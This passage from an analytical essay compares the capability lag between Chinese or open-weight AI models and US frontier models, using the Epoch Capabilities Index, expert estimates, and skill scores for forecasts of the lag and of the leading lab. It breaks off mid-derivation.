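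The forecasters are not usually this lenient. A year earlier Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher quoted in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), had praised them for grading themselves harshly. This prediction was one of only two hits they recorded among their ten for 2026. Because it was worded as "a major leaderboard (e.g. ...)", they could choose a board after the fact. With dozens of boards in existence, a forecast that any one of them will briefly have a Chinese leader is much safer than a forecast about one named board.

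In *The State of AI Report 2026*, the forecasters themselves described the frontier as "a three-lab race" between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Benaich, 2026), which suggests they did not think China had overtaken any of the three.

scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2), partly from Moonshot's own published benchmark results. Claude Fable 5 scored about 160 by the same method, which makes it about 96% likely to have been the better model. Before the calculation, scaling01's readers had guessed that Kimi K3 would score 158 to 159, and a conversion from Artificial Analysis' index had given 158.3. Kimi K3 was weaker across the ECI's tests than its place on Artificial Analysis' more popular index had led people to expect. In research mathematics, it was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

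scaling01 also thought the apparent catch-up was partly an accident of timing, because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models. It expected talk of a catch-up to end once Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 came out. Both arrived in the first three days of September, and both scored well above Kimi K3 on the ECI.

Chinese developers have continued to release models quickly since then. *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* (OhmyNews, 2026) compares three November releases: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Tencent's Hy4 and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, DeepSeek's model scored 36.8 without tools, far below Claude Opus 5's 56.3. With search and code execution, it scored 63.9 to Opus 5's 63.6. Claude Opus 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model by then, so the second result doesn't show that DeepSeek had taken the lead. Tencent acknowledged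 still being behind in research-level mathematics and long programming tasks, and Alibaba published no benchmark scores.

SuperCLUE, a Chinese ranking, also places a US model first. In its November test of 19 models, Gemini 4 Argon led with 73.62, while the top Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 61.46, as reported in 快科技's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026). Even on Arena's web-page board, the best Chinese model in late November, Qwen4-Max, was ninth and 70 points behind the leader, according to IT之家.

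### Chips, distillation and talent as predictors

Computing power was a poor guide to which American company would lead, but it has been a much better guide to which country would. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures showing that the United States has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China just over 14%. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the United States has about a 16-fold advantage in training compute.

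By the earlier rough estimate of 5 to 9 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, a 16-fold advantage is worth

$$5 \times \log_{10} 16 \approx 6 \quad\text{to}\quad 9 \times \log_{10} 16 \approx 11 \text{ points}$$

Kimi K3 was about six points behind the record when it came out. The difference in compute could account for that whole gap, and if the higher estimate is right, Chinese developers must have made up some of the difference in other ways. Compute predicts the leading country better than the leading company, partly because the ratio between the two countries is so large. The United States also has several strong contenders, so a Chinese developer has to beat whichever of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is ahead, and a bad year for one of them hardly helps.

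It is harder to say how much of this advantage comes from export controls. China's largest contract chip maker, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Heffernan reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that only about 23% of SMIC's advanced chips work, compared with more than 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. By some comparisons, Huawei's Ascend 950 runs at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. But American companies were ahead before the controls began, and they spend far more. Goldman Sachs projected that the five largest American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, and China's four largest technology companies $102 billion.

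Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own industry. Huawei had about 28% of the Chinese market for AI chips in the first half of 2026, close behind Nvidia's 34%. Chinese developers also get around the controls by using smuggled chips and renting data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates that each of these sources accounts for more than a fifth of the computing power they could use by the end of 2026. It expects rented capacity abroad to almost triple in 2027, much of it in South-East Asia. A forecaster who looks only at chips inside China would miss this rented capacity, much of which the US government could cut off by changing its rules.

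Distillation is the second disputed cause. A developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, or uses the stronger model to grade its own model's answers, and so gains some of the skill without paying for the original research. Anthropic has repeatedly reported large-scale attempts that it traced to Chinese labs. American critics accused Moonshot of using distillation for Kimi K3, and of training on restricted chips in Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

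The Institute for Progress estimates, using a model, that distillation cancels about half of the lead that American compute would otherwise give, but public evidence can't settle whether that figure is right. scaling01 found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index since about August to October 2025, and listed several explanations besides distillation: catching up is easier when others have shown which ideas work, developers can train for well-known kinds of test, and the two fastest Chinese labs may have been lucky.

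Most of these explanations apply less as the follower catches up. A developer can narrow the gap by training its model on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation, but it has less to learn from those answers once the two models are level. If distillation explains much of China's progress, extending the recent trend will predict a Chinese lead too early.

Trends in talent favour China more clearly, but their effects are slow. The Decoder reported from Stanford's data that China produces more AI research papers and gets more citations than the United States, and that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Researchers who moved there earlier mostly built today's leading models, so a fall in arrivals would affect the rankings only after some years, which is a reason to be less sure about who will lead in 2030 than in 2027.

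### When could the lead pass to China?

scaling01 projected trends on two indexes and got opposite results. On Artificial Analysis' index, the best Chinese models overtake the best American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot alone passes Anthropic in February 2027. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Chinese models never catch up. scaling01 trusts the ECI more, because agent tasks and short programming problems, where Chinese models had improved fastest, made up 58% of the other index's weight. Both projections assume that the trends continue, and too few new models have been released to test either one, so neither is a reliable guide to when China might take the lead.

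The past record is less reassuring for the United States than it looks. All 20 models in the earlier table of ECI records are American. If each new record had an independent chance *p* of being Chinese, the probability of that run would be

$$(1-p)^{20}$$

which is still 5% when *p* is 14%. At about seven records a year, a 14% chance each time would give China a 65% chance of at least one record within a year. Twenty American records in a row therefore can't rule out a Chinese one soon.

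GPT-6 Astra scores about ten points above Kimi K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and no model has beaten the previous ECI record by more than seven. If a Chinese developer closed the gap at the pace of Meta's recovery, about nine points in a year, it would catch up in just over a year. Newer Chinese models may be closer, but OpenAI has also released models since Astra. Based on these numbers, I estimate a less than 2% chance that a Chinese model will lead the ECI at the end of 2026, and perhaps a 20% chance that one will at the end of 2028.

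## How far behind are the followers, and how steady is the lag?

Chinese models that set a new national record in 2025 or 2026 were typically about five months behind the United States on the ECI. Using a different counting rule can change that figure by two months, and using a different test can change it by more.

### Working out a lag

Suppose a follower releases a model with score *s* at time *t*, and *T*(*s*) is the first date on which the leader had a model that scored at least *s*. The lag is

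$$L = t - T(s)$$

When the follower is China, *T*(*s*) is the date on which any American company first reached the score. Here are three Chinese models from the July 2026 edition of Epoch AI's data:

| Model | Released | ECI | First American model at that level | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 19 May 2026 | 153.19 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.43), 18 November 2025 | 182 days, or 6.0 months |
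| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 20 April 2026 | 151.41 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.43), 18 November 2025 | 153 days, or 5.0 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 24 April 2026 | 149.73 | GPT-5 (150.00), 7 August 2025 | 260 days, or 8.5 months |

GPT-5 scores slightly higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and no earlier American model reached 149.73, so the strict rule gives the same date as treating the two scores as equal.

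DeepSeek released its model four days after Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, but DeepSeek's lag was three and a half months longer. A country's lag is the lag of its best company, so its other companies can be much further behind.

Small changes in the scores can also move a lag by weeks. In Epoch AI's September edition, Qwen3.7-Max rose to 153.55 and Gemini 3 Pro fell to 153.06, each a change of less than half a point. That made GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December, the first American model to reach Qwen3.7-Max's score, and cut the lag from 182 days to 159.

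The formula also slightly understates how far behind followers are, because the leader's score rises in jumps. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, has 157.33 points in the September edition (the 155.5 mentioned earlier was preliminary). That puts it above GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March. The formula counts from GPT-5.4 Pro and gives a lag of 4.4 months, although Kimi K3 has not matched that model. Counting from GPT-5.3 Codex gives 5.3 months, which overstates the lag because Kimi K3 has passed that model. scaling01 reports both ends of this range, which seems the most honest approach.

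Measurement error adds more uncertainty than the jumps do. The ECI record rises 14 points a year, so one point corresponds to about 26 days. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Its lag would be 7.1 months at the bottom of that interval and 2.8 months at the top.

### The Chinese lag since 2025

The next table applies the formula, using the September scores, to every Chinese model that beat all earlier Chinese models between January 2025 and the start of August 2026.

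| Chinese record | Released | ECI | First American model at that level | Lag (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 | o1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | 145.0 | o3 | 5.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 |
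| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March 2026 | 149.4 | GPT-5 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

The average lag is 5.2 months, with a standard deviation of 1.8 months. DeepSeek-R1 has by far the shortest lag. The last four lags are between 4.4 and 5.2 months.

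These lags are measured on release days, so they understate how far behind the follower usually is. Between releases, the lag grows by a day every day. On 26 January 2026, the best Chinese model was still DeepSeek-V3.2, and the lag had reached 9.4 months. The release of Kimi K2.5 the next day cut it to 5.7 months.

Epoch AI therefore averages the lag over days. In a study with data to December 2025, it found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months. It treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point.

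Epoch AI's minimum lag is much longer than R1's five weeks, probably because Epoch AI measures from an earlier date. R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-mini, the last record-setting American model it had surpassed. The 14-month maximum is the time between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2, the first Chinese model that Epoch AI counts as having caught up with GPT-4.

The one-point tolerance can change a lag by almost a year. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, from June 2024, scored 0.85 points less than GPT-4. Under the strict rule its lag is 14.8 months, because GPT-4 had reached that level in March 2023. With the tolerance, Qwen2-72B counts as GPT-4's equal. The first American model clearly ahead of it is then Claude 3 Opus, which makes the lag 3.3 months. The two results differ so much because the American record had barely moved for a year.

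### Have open-weight models fallen further behind?

Epoch AI has published three estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best models of any kind. A 2024 study, which did not use the ECI, put the lag at about a year. The later estimates were 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026.

The last two use different methods. In October 2025 Epoch AI measured the time between the two groups reaching the same score, and averaged it over all the scores both had reached. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

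In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how far the best open-weight model lagged on each day from 1 January to 28 May. It drew random samples from its benchmark results and refitted the ECI to each sample. The open-weight model counted as having caught up with an older record holder if it beat that model in at least 5% of the refits. This rule is lenient, since a model that is probably worse can still pass. When Epoch AI required a higher score instead, the average lag rose from four months to six.

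So one change of rule moved the lag by two months, twice the reported increase between the studies. To separate the models from the method, we can apply the formula to every day and average, using the September scores throughout:

| Average lag in months | 2024 | 2025 | January to July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese models | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Open-weight models | 9 | 5 | 7 |

(The rows are similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.)

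The lag did fall sharply after 2024. No open-weight model matched GPT-4's score until Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, and no Chinese model did until Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B that September.

The increase from 3 months to 4 probably isn't real. Under the single rule, the average open-weight lag was 6.8 months from January 2024 to October 2025 and 6.6 months from January to July 2026. The lag did grow between 2025 and 2026, but by less than it often changes within a year; during 2025 the daily lag ranged from 1.1 to 8.5 months.

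The score gap also supports the longer estimates. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points in early 2026 (90% interval 7 to 11). At 14 points a year, 8 points equal almost seven months, which is much closer to the strict estimate of six months than to the headline estimate of four.

### Single companies are less steady

The formula works for companies too, if *T*(*s*) is the date on which any other company first reached the score. On 2 August 2026 the lags were as follows, again with the September scores:

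| Company | Best model | ECI | Lag on 2 August 2026 (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 4.9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 7.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 7.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 7.7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 8.4 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 19.5 |

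The formula gives four companies the same lag of 7.7 months because all four scores lie between Gemini 3 Pro's and GPT-5.2 Pro's, though their real positions differ a little.

By this measure, Google, Meta and xAI were further behind than the two best Chinese companies. China trailed the United States at that point because OpenAI and Anthropic were far ahead.

A company's lag can also change greatly in a day. Meta's was 18.8 months on 7 April 2026, when its best scored model was still Llama 4 Maverick, and fell to 4.6 months the next day, when it released Muse Spark. China's lag has not changed this much since 2024, because when one Chinese company fell behind, another usually released a strong model.

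### The scores that followers have not reached

All these lags are measured backwards from a follower's model. One can also start from the leader's model and measure how long a follower takes to match it, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap.

The ten American records from o1-mini to GPT-5.3 Codex took 3.8 to 9.4 months to match, with an average of 6.5 months. The average lag is shorter, at 5.2 months, because a follower that matches a record usually beats it, and so starts closer to the next one.

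Some records have no match yet, and an average over matched ones leaves them out. This made the October 2025 estimate too low. At that time o3 was six months old, and no open-weight model in Epoch AI's data had caught up with it, so o3's score could not enter the average. Kimi K2.5 finally passed that score in January 2026, after 9.4 months. (There was an error in the other direction too. Epoch AI warned that several new open-weight models had no ECI score yet, so the current gap probably looked larger than it was.)

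Three American records were still waiting for a Chinese match on 2 August 2026:

- GPT-5.4 Pro, after 150 days
- GPT-5.5 Pro, after 101 days
- Claude Fable 5, after 54 days

Averaging these in as if the waits were over would be wrong, and so would dropping them. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they often use the Kaplan-Meier method. For each length of wait, the method takes the records still unmatched just before that point and calculates the share that a follower matched then. Multiplying together the shares left unmatched at each point up to a given length gives the chance that a record lasts longer than that.

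The median wait is 6.6 months for the ten matched records alone, and 7.1 months when the three unmatched ones are included using the Kaplan-Meier method. The correction is small because none of the three had been unmatched for unusually long. It would be larger if one of them were still unmatched a year later.

### The same model on different tests

Kimi K3 convinced some observers that the lag had almost disappeared. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* puts the lag at a couple of weeks and cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that the model had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) judged that Kimi K3 exceeded or nearly matched the most advanced publicly released American models.

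The size of the lag depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Kimi K3's lag at release |
| --- | --- |
| Arena's board for web pages | none, since it ranked first |
| Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Arena's text board | 5.3 to 7.9 months |
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | more than 7 months |

The figures for Artificial Analysis' index come from scaling01, who found that Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The FrontierMath figure is the age of GPT-5.2 Pro, which still beat Kimi K3 on that benchmark.

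For Arena's text board, the calculation uses Kimi K3's rating of 1,488 in late November. Gemini 3 had started at 1,501 a year earlier. Ratings drift as more votes come in, so Gemini 3 may later have fallen below 1,488, but Claude Opus 4.6 was above that level by early 2026. Counting from Gemini 3 gives the high end of the range, and counting from Claude Opus 4.6 gives the low end.

Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model on that board in late November, so by then the lag had grown to between 9 and 12 months. Arena's top rating can take a year to rise a few dozen points, so the small percentage gap that Stanford HAI reported for March can still mean a long lag.

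Kimi K3's lag on the ECI was normal compared with the three previous Chinese records, which lagged by 4.6 to 5.2 months. Fedasiuk is right that six to eight months overstated the release-day lag by then, but it already did in April.

The lag for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, varies even more. On coding tests that Z.ai ran itself, scaling01 found it close to Claude Opus 4.8, which was 19 days old. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. On those, scaling01 found that GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was 6.7 months old. The lag was even longer if another American model reached that level before Opus 4.5.

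scaling01 reads this as a sign of distillation or of training for well-known kinds of test. American companies block many dangerous cyber requests, so a rival can't easily copy that skill. One model is weak evidence for this, but Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, where developers can't tune for the questions. If tuning added three points to a follower's ECI score, its true lag would be about two and a half months longer.

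### Models that leaders have not released

All of these lags count from release dates, but a developer has its model earlier than that. If the leader holds its models for a time *h*<sub>L</sub> before release and the follower holds its own for *h*<sub>F</sub>, the lag between finished models is

$$L_{\text{internal}} = L + h_L - h_F$$

Only the difference between the two delays matters. If both sides wait two months, the lag stays the same.

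Claude Mythos Preview gives an idea of how long the delay between staff access and release can be. scaling01 reports that Anthropic's staff had access to it from 24 February 2026, though perhaps not to the final version. Anthropic gave it to partner organisations 42 days later, on 7 April. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller version of the same model, came out 105 days after staff got access to Mythos Preview.

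Suppose that American developers generally have delays like these and that Moonshot AI releases a model two weeks after finishing it. Kimi K3's lag on the ECI would become:

| American delay | Moonshot AI's delay | Kimi K3's lag (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | none | 4.4 |
| 42 days | 14 days | 5.3 |
| 105 days | 14 days | 7.4 |

The last row may overstate China's lag, because Anthropic held Mythos back for unusual reasons. But long delays are not new, since OpenAI took 117 days to release o3 after announcing it. If the announced version was already as good as the released one, Kimi K2 Thinking was 10.5 months behind rather than 6.7.

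Counting a single hidden model often changes a follower's lag less than people expect, because it matters only if that model was the first to reach the follower's score. For example, scaling01 estimates that Mythos would score about 161 on the ECI, well above Kimi K3. But GPT-5.4 Pro had passed Kimi K3's level by 5 March, so counting Mythos from 24 February lengthens Kimi K3's lag by only nine days.

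It can change the forward-looking gap much more. A forum discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, confuses the two. The opening post compared Kimi K2.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 on Artificial Analysis' index and concluded that China was less than two months behind if Mythos didn't count. A reply argued that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, so the true gap was about six months.

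But Kimi K2.6 was far below Mythos' level, so we can't infer much from the age of Mythos about when leading models first reached Kimi K2.6's level. The six months make more sense as a guess at how long a Chinese developer would need to match Mythos. The lag for a score of 161 is measured from 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, or from 58 days earlier if Mythos is counted.

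## Have forecasts of the lag done better than forecasts of the leader?

The record so far doesn't show that forecasts of the lag have done better than forecasts of the leader. Experts who gave numerical estimates of China's lag in 2023 and 2024 overestimated it, some by more than a year. The lag roughly halved from 2024 to 2025, while a forecast that OpenAI would stay first on the ECI throughout 2025 would have been right on 89% of days. In 2026, simple forecasts of the lag did not improve on persistence (assuming no change) any more than simple forecasts of the leader did.

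### What experts said about China's lag

Nearly all of these experts were estimating the lag at the time rather than predicting a future one. That should be easier, because later events can't make an estimate of the present wrong.

In June 2023 Toner, Xiao and Ding reported that Chinese AI researchers they had spoken with put Chinese language models at least two or three years behind the best American ones. In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said the lag was two years, according to Le (2024) in the South China Morning Post. Eric Schmidt also said about two years, in the Noema interview *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*. He thought the shortage of the best chips would slow Chinese developers but not stop them.

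In November 2024, Schmidt told a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind China in AI, about a year after telling the same forum that it was ahead (Mao and Patel, 2024, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*). He pointed to China's electricity supply, subsidies and home-built chips. In a Bloomberg interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had been convinced that China was two to two and a half years behind, but that new models such as Alibaba's Qwen showed he was wrong. He now thought China had caught up or was very close.

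In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said that Chinese models were perhaps "only a matter of months behind" (Gülen 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*).

To check these estimates, we can take the American model that held the ECI record on the day and count how long after its release a Chinese model matched its score. (Looking backwards from the best Chinese model wouldn't work for the early estimates. The ECI's data start in January 2023, so they can't show a lag of two years before 2025.)

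| Who | When | Estimate of China's lag | American record at the time | Time until a Chinese model matched it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding | June 2023 | at least 2 to 3 years | GPT-4 | 18 months |
| Tsai | April 2024 | 2 years | Claude 3 Opus | 10 months at most |
| Schmidt | November 2024 | none, with the US falling behind | o1-mini | 4 months |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | "a matter of months" | GPT-5.2 Pro | 7 months |

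Tsai's estimate of a two-year lag was at least 14 months too long. Schmidt's two-year estimate was also at least 14 months too long if he meant the American records of 2024, because Chinese developers matched all of them within 10 months. The estimate from June 2023 was at least six months too long.

A measurement from the same month predicted the lag better than the researchers' impressions did. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding said that Chinese labs had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on various benchmarks. Someone who expected them to take as long to match GPT-4 would have been wrong by six months at most. Ding also expected Chinese labs to follow rather than lead, because the best of them had to meet commercial targets and would invest in a new direction only after someone else had shown it worked.

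When Schmidt reversed his view, he was wrong about which country was ahead. But if we read "caught up" as a lag of zero, his estimate of the lag was only about four months off, far closer than his earlier one.

Hassabis was right that the Chinese lag was "a matter of months", but the phrase covers anything from two to eleven months, so he was unlikely to be wrong. The lag on the ECI has stayed within that range since early 2025. Such a broad estimate is little help to a planner who needs to know whether a rival is three months behind or nine.

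### Published lags as forecasts

Schmidt forecast in 2017 that the United States would keep its lead for five more years and that China would catch up "extremely quickly", according to the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017). The United States kept its lead for those five years. Schmidt gave no deadline for China to catch up, so we can't measure that part's error in months, but four years after the five-year period ended, no Chinese model has led the ECI.

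We can get more numbers by treating published measurements of the lag as forecasts. A government that plans next year's rules around a report that open-weight models are a year behind assumes the lag will persist. The table below compares three published lags with what followed, using the strict rule from the previous section (a follower catches up when its score is at least as high).

| Published lag | Length | Period that followed | Average lag in that period | Error |
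| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight models, 2024 study | about 12 months | 2025 | 5 months | 7 months |
| Open-weight models, October 2025 study | 3.5 months | January to July 2026 | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| Chinese models, data to December 2025 | 7 months | January to 2 August 2026 | 6.4 months | 0.6 months |

All three come from Epoch AI. The result for Chinese models is very good. The first row is the strongest evidence against the idea that the lag is easier to forecast than the leader. Someone who relied on the 2024 study would have expected a lag more than twice as long as the real one, while the simple forecast that OpenAI would stay in first place was wrong on only 39 days of 2025.

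Part of the drop from 12 months came from a change of method. In 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. But in the October 2025 study, Epoch AI rated the same Llama model level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the leader, until o1-mini came out in September 2024. Open-weight models were therefore about a year behind in the late summer of 2024 by the first method, but not behind at all by the second. The lag still fell from 9 months in 2024 to 5 in 2025 under a single rule, so the change of method can't explain the whole error.

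The error in the second row also depends on how the lag is measured. It would be only half a month against Epoch AI's own estimate of 4 months for early 2026, which used a more lenient rule.

Forecasting the score gap instead of the lag doesn't avoid this problem, because the size of a point changed between editions of the ECI. GPT-5 scored almost 6 points more than o3 in the October edition and less than 3 points more in the May edition, although neither model had changed. Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight models and the leader at 7 points in October 2025 and at 8 points for early 2026, but these similar figures don't show that a forecast succeeded.

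Even the direction of the trend depends on the data. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis' index and finds that the lag peaked at almost 10 months in December 2024, with DeepSeek-V3, then shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months. A forecaster would have expected the lag to grow after January 2025 based on the first trend, but to shrink based on the second.

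The 10-month lag comes from Artificial Analysis' index, on which DeepSeek-V3 was level with Claude 3 Opus. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 scored well above Claude 3 Opus, and the first American model at its level was o1-mini, so the lag was 3.4 months. A question about the lag therefore has to specify an index and a rule, just as a question about the leader has to specify a leaderboard. If the answer is for a particular purpose, the question should also specify the skill. In October 2026, for example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities.

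### Comparing months with names

We can't directly compare an error of 1.5 months with a Brier score of 0.73, because the size of the error depends on the unit (the same error would be about 45 in days), while a Brier score has no units and can't exceed 2.

Lag forecasts can be scored as right or wrong, like leader forecasts, by allowing a margin of error, but there is no neutral way to choose the margin. From 1 January to 2 August 2026, the persistence forecast from 90 days earlier gave the right ECI leader on 64% of days. It came within two months of the Chinese lag on 74% of days, but within one month on only 51%. The lag was therefore easier to forecast than the leader with a two-month margin and harder with a one-month margin.

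The skill score avoids both problems by dividing each forecast's error by the error of the persistence forecast for the same question:

$$S = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{persistence}}}$$

Skill scores have no units, so we can use them to compare forecasts of the lag, which are in months, with forecasts of the leader, which are names. A perfect forecast scores 1, or 100%. A forecast as accurate as persistence scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. If persistence is off by two months on average when forecasting the lag and a second forecast is off by one, the second forecast scores 50%.

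A high score means that a forecast beat persistence, which is easier when persistence does badly. It doesn't mean that the question was easy to forecast. Which country leads has been the easiest question, for example, but no forecast can show skill on it. On the ECI, the persistence forecast of the United States has been correct every day since 2023, so its error is zero and the formula would divide by zero.

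### Both questions on the same days

To compare the two directly, we can forecast the Chinese lag and the leading company for each day from 1 January to 2 August 2026, using the ECI's September scores throughout. On 1 March, for example, the best Chinese model was Kimi K2.5, which put China 6.8 months behind. A persistence forecast, which assumes no change from 90 days earlier, gave a lag of 7.5 months and so missed by 0.7 months. The persistence forecast for the leader was Google, but OpenAI led on 1 March, so that forecast got the worst possible Brier score of 2.

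Over all 214 days, the persistence forecast, which reuses the values from 90 days earlier, was off on the lag by an average of 44.2 days (about 1.5 months). It was wrong about the leader on 78 of those days, which gives an average Brier score of 0.73.

The alternative to persistence is to forecast from a long-run average. For the lag, one option is the 7 months that Epoch AI calculated for the period since 2023. That forecast missed by 36.4 days on average, so its skill score is

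$$S = 1 - \frac{36.4}{44.2} \approx 0.18$$

For the leader, the closest equivalent is to name OpenAI every day, because it had led most often. That forecast was wrong on the 55 days when Anthropic led, compared with 78 wrong days for persistence, so

$$S = 1 - \frac{55}{78} \approx 0.29$$

The table also includes a second version of each forecast. The second lag forecast uses the average for 2025 alone, measured with the strict rule. The second leader forecast gives each company a probability equal to its share of days in first place from 29 February 2024 to the end of 2025. The last column repeats the comparison with persistence from 180 days earlier.

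| Forecast for every day | Average error | Skill against 90-day persistence | Skill against 180-day persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lag of 7 months | 1.2 months | 18% | 43% |
| Lag of 4.9 months | 1.6 months | −8% | 24% |
| OpenAI 100% | Brier 0.51 | 29% | 29% |
| OpenAI 76%, Anthropic 18%, Google 6% | Brier 0.39 | 46% | 46% |

(The averages include data up to the end of 2025, which is later than some of the persistence forecasts could use. This flatters all four forecasts a little, mostly in the last column.)

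Both leader forecasts did better than both lag forecasts when measured against 90-day persistence. The 2025 average did worse than assuming that the lag would stay the same, because it included the months after DeepSeek-R1, when the lag was unusually short. Measured against 180-day persistence, the leader and lag forecasts did about equally well. The persistence forecast's error on the lag grew from 1.5 months to 2.1, which left more room for improvement. Its error on the leader happened to be the same at 90 and 180 days. It was wrong on 23 days because Google had led briefly the previous autumn, and on 55 because Anthropic took the lead in June.

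### How far to trust the result

The scores for forecasts of the leader depend on whether Claude Fable 5 was really better than GPT-5.5 Pro, which is about 61% likely. If GPT-5.5 Pro was better, OpenAI led on all 214 days, and a forecast that named OpenAI every day would have a skill score of 100% instead of 29%.

The same mistake would not affect the lag forecasts, because no Chinese model had reached either score by 2 August. Errors lower on the scale do affect the lag, but less. For example, using the July edition's lag for Qwen3.7-Max would make China's lag 23 days longer from mid-May to mid-July and lower the 7-month forecast's skill score from 18% to 17%.

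A small measurement error is less likely to make a good forecast look bad when the question is about the lag rather than the leader, so a few results are better evidence of the forecaster's skill. This doesn't mean the lag is easier to forecast.

The 214 days also contain far fewer than 214 independent results, because the lead changed once and the American model that China had matched changed four times. Market prices can't answer the question either. The traders' skill score of about 70% on Arena came entirely from one month. It also measures how well people with fresh news forecast a different leaderboard, while the lag forecasts above are just averages.

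The lag has been fairly steady since 2025. Someone who assumed in 2026 that China's lag would be the same three months later was typically wrong by about six weeks, on a lag of about six months, which is accurate enough for many plans. But the same assumption failed badly between 2024 and 2025, when the lag halved, and a forecaster at the end of 2024 had no obvious way to predict that.

To test the claim properly, forecasters would have to answer both questions on the same day, for the same index, and give a range for the lag as well as probabilities for the companies. The test would take a long time, because the leader on the ECI has changed only about four times a year since GPT-4 lost the lead. Even five years of forecasts would cover only about 20 changes.

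## Why might a gap be easier to predict than a name?

The forecasting record is too short to show whether the lag is easier to forecast than the leader, but we can use simple mathematics to work out when it should be. The answer depends mostly on how far apart two developers are relative to how much their next scores could vary.

### One favourite and one rival

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether developer A or developer B will have the higher ECI score in three months. A is the favourite and should be *d* points ahead on average. The actual difference could be larger or smaller, and it could be negative, which would mean that B leads. If it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, then

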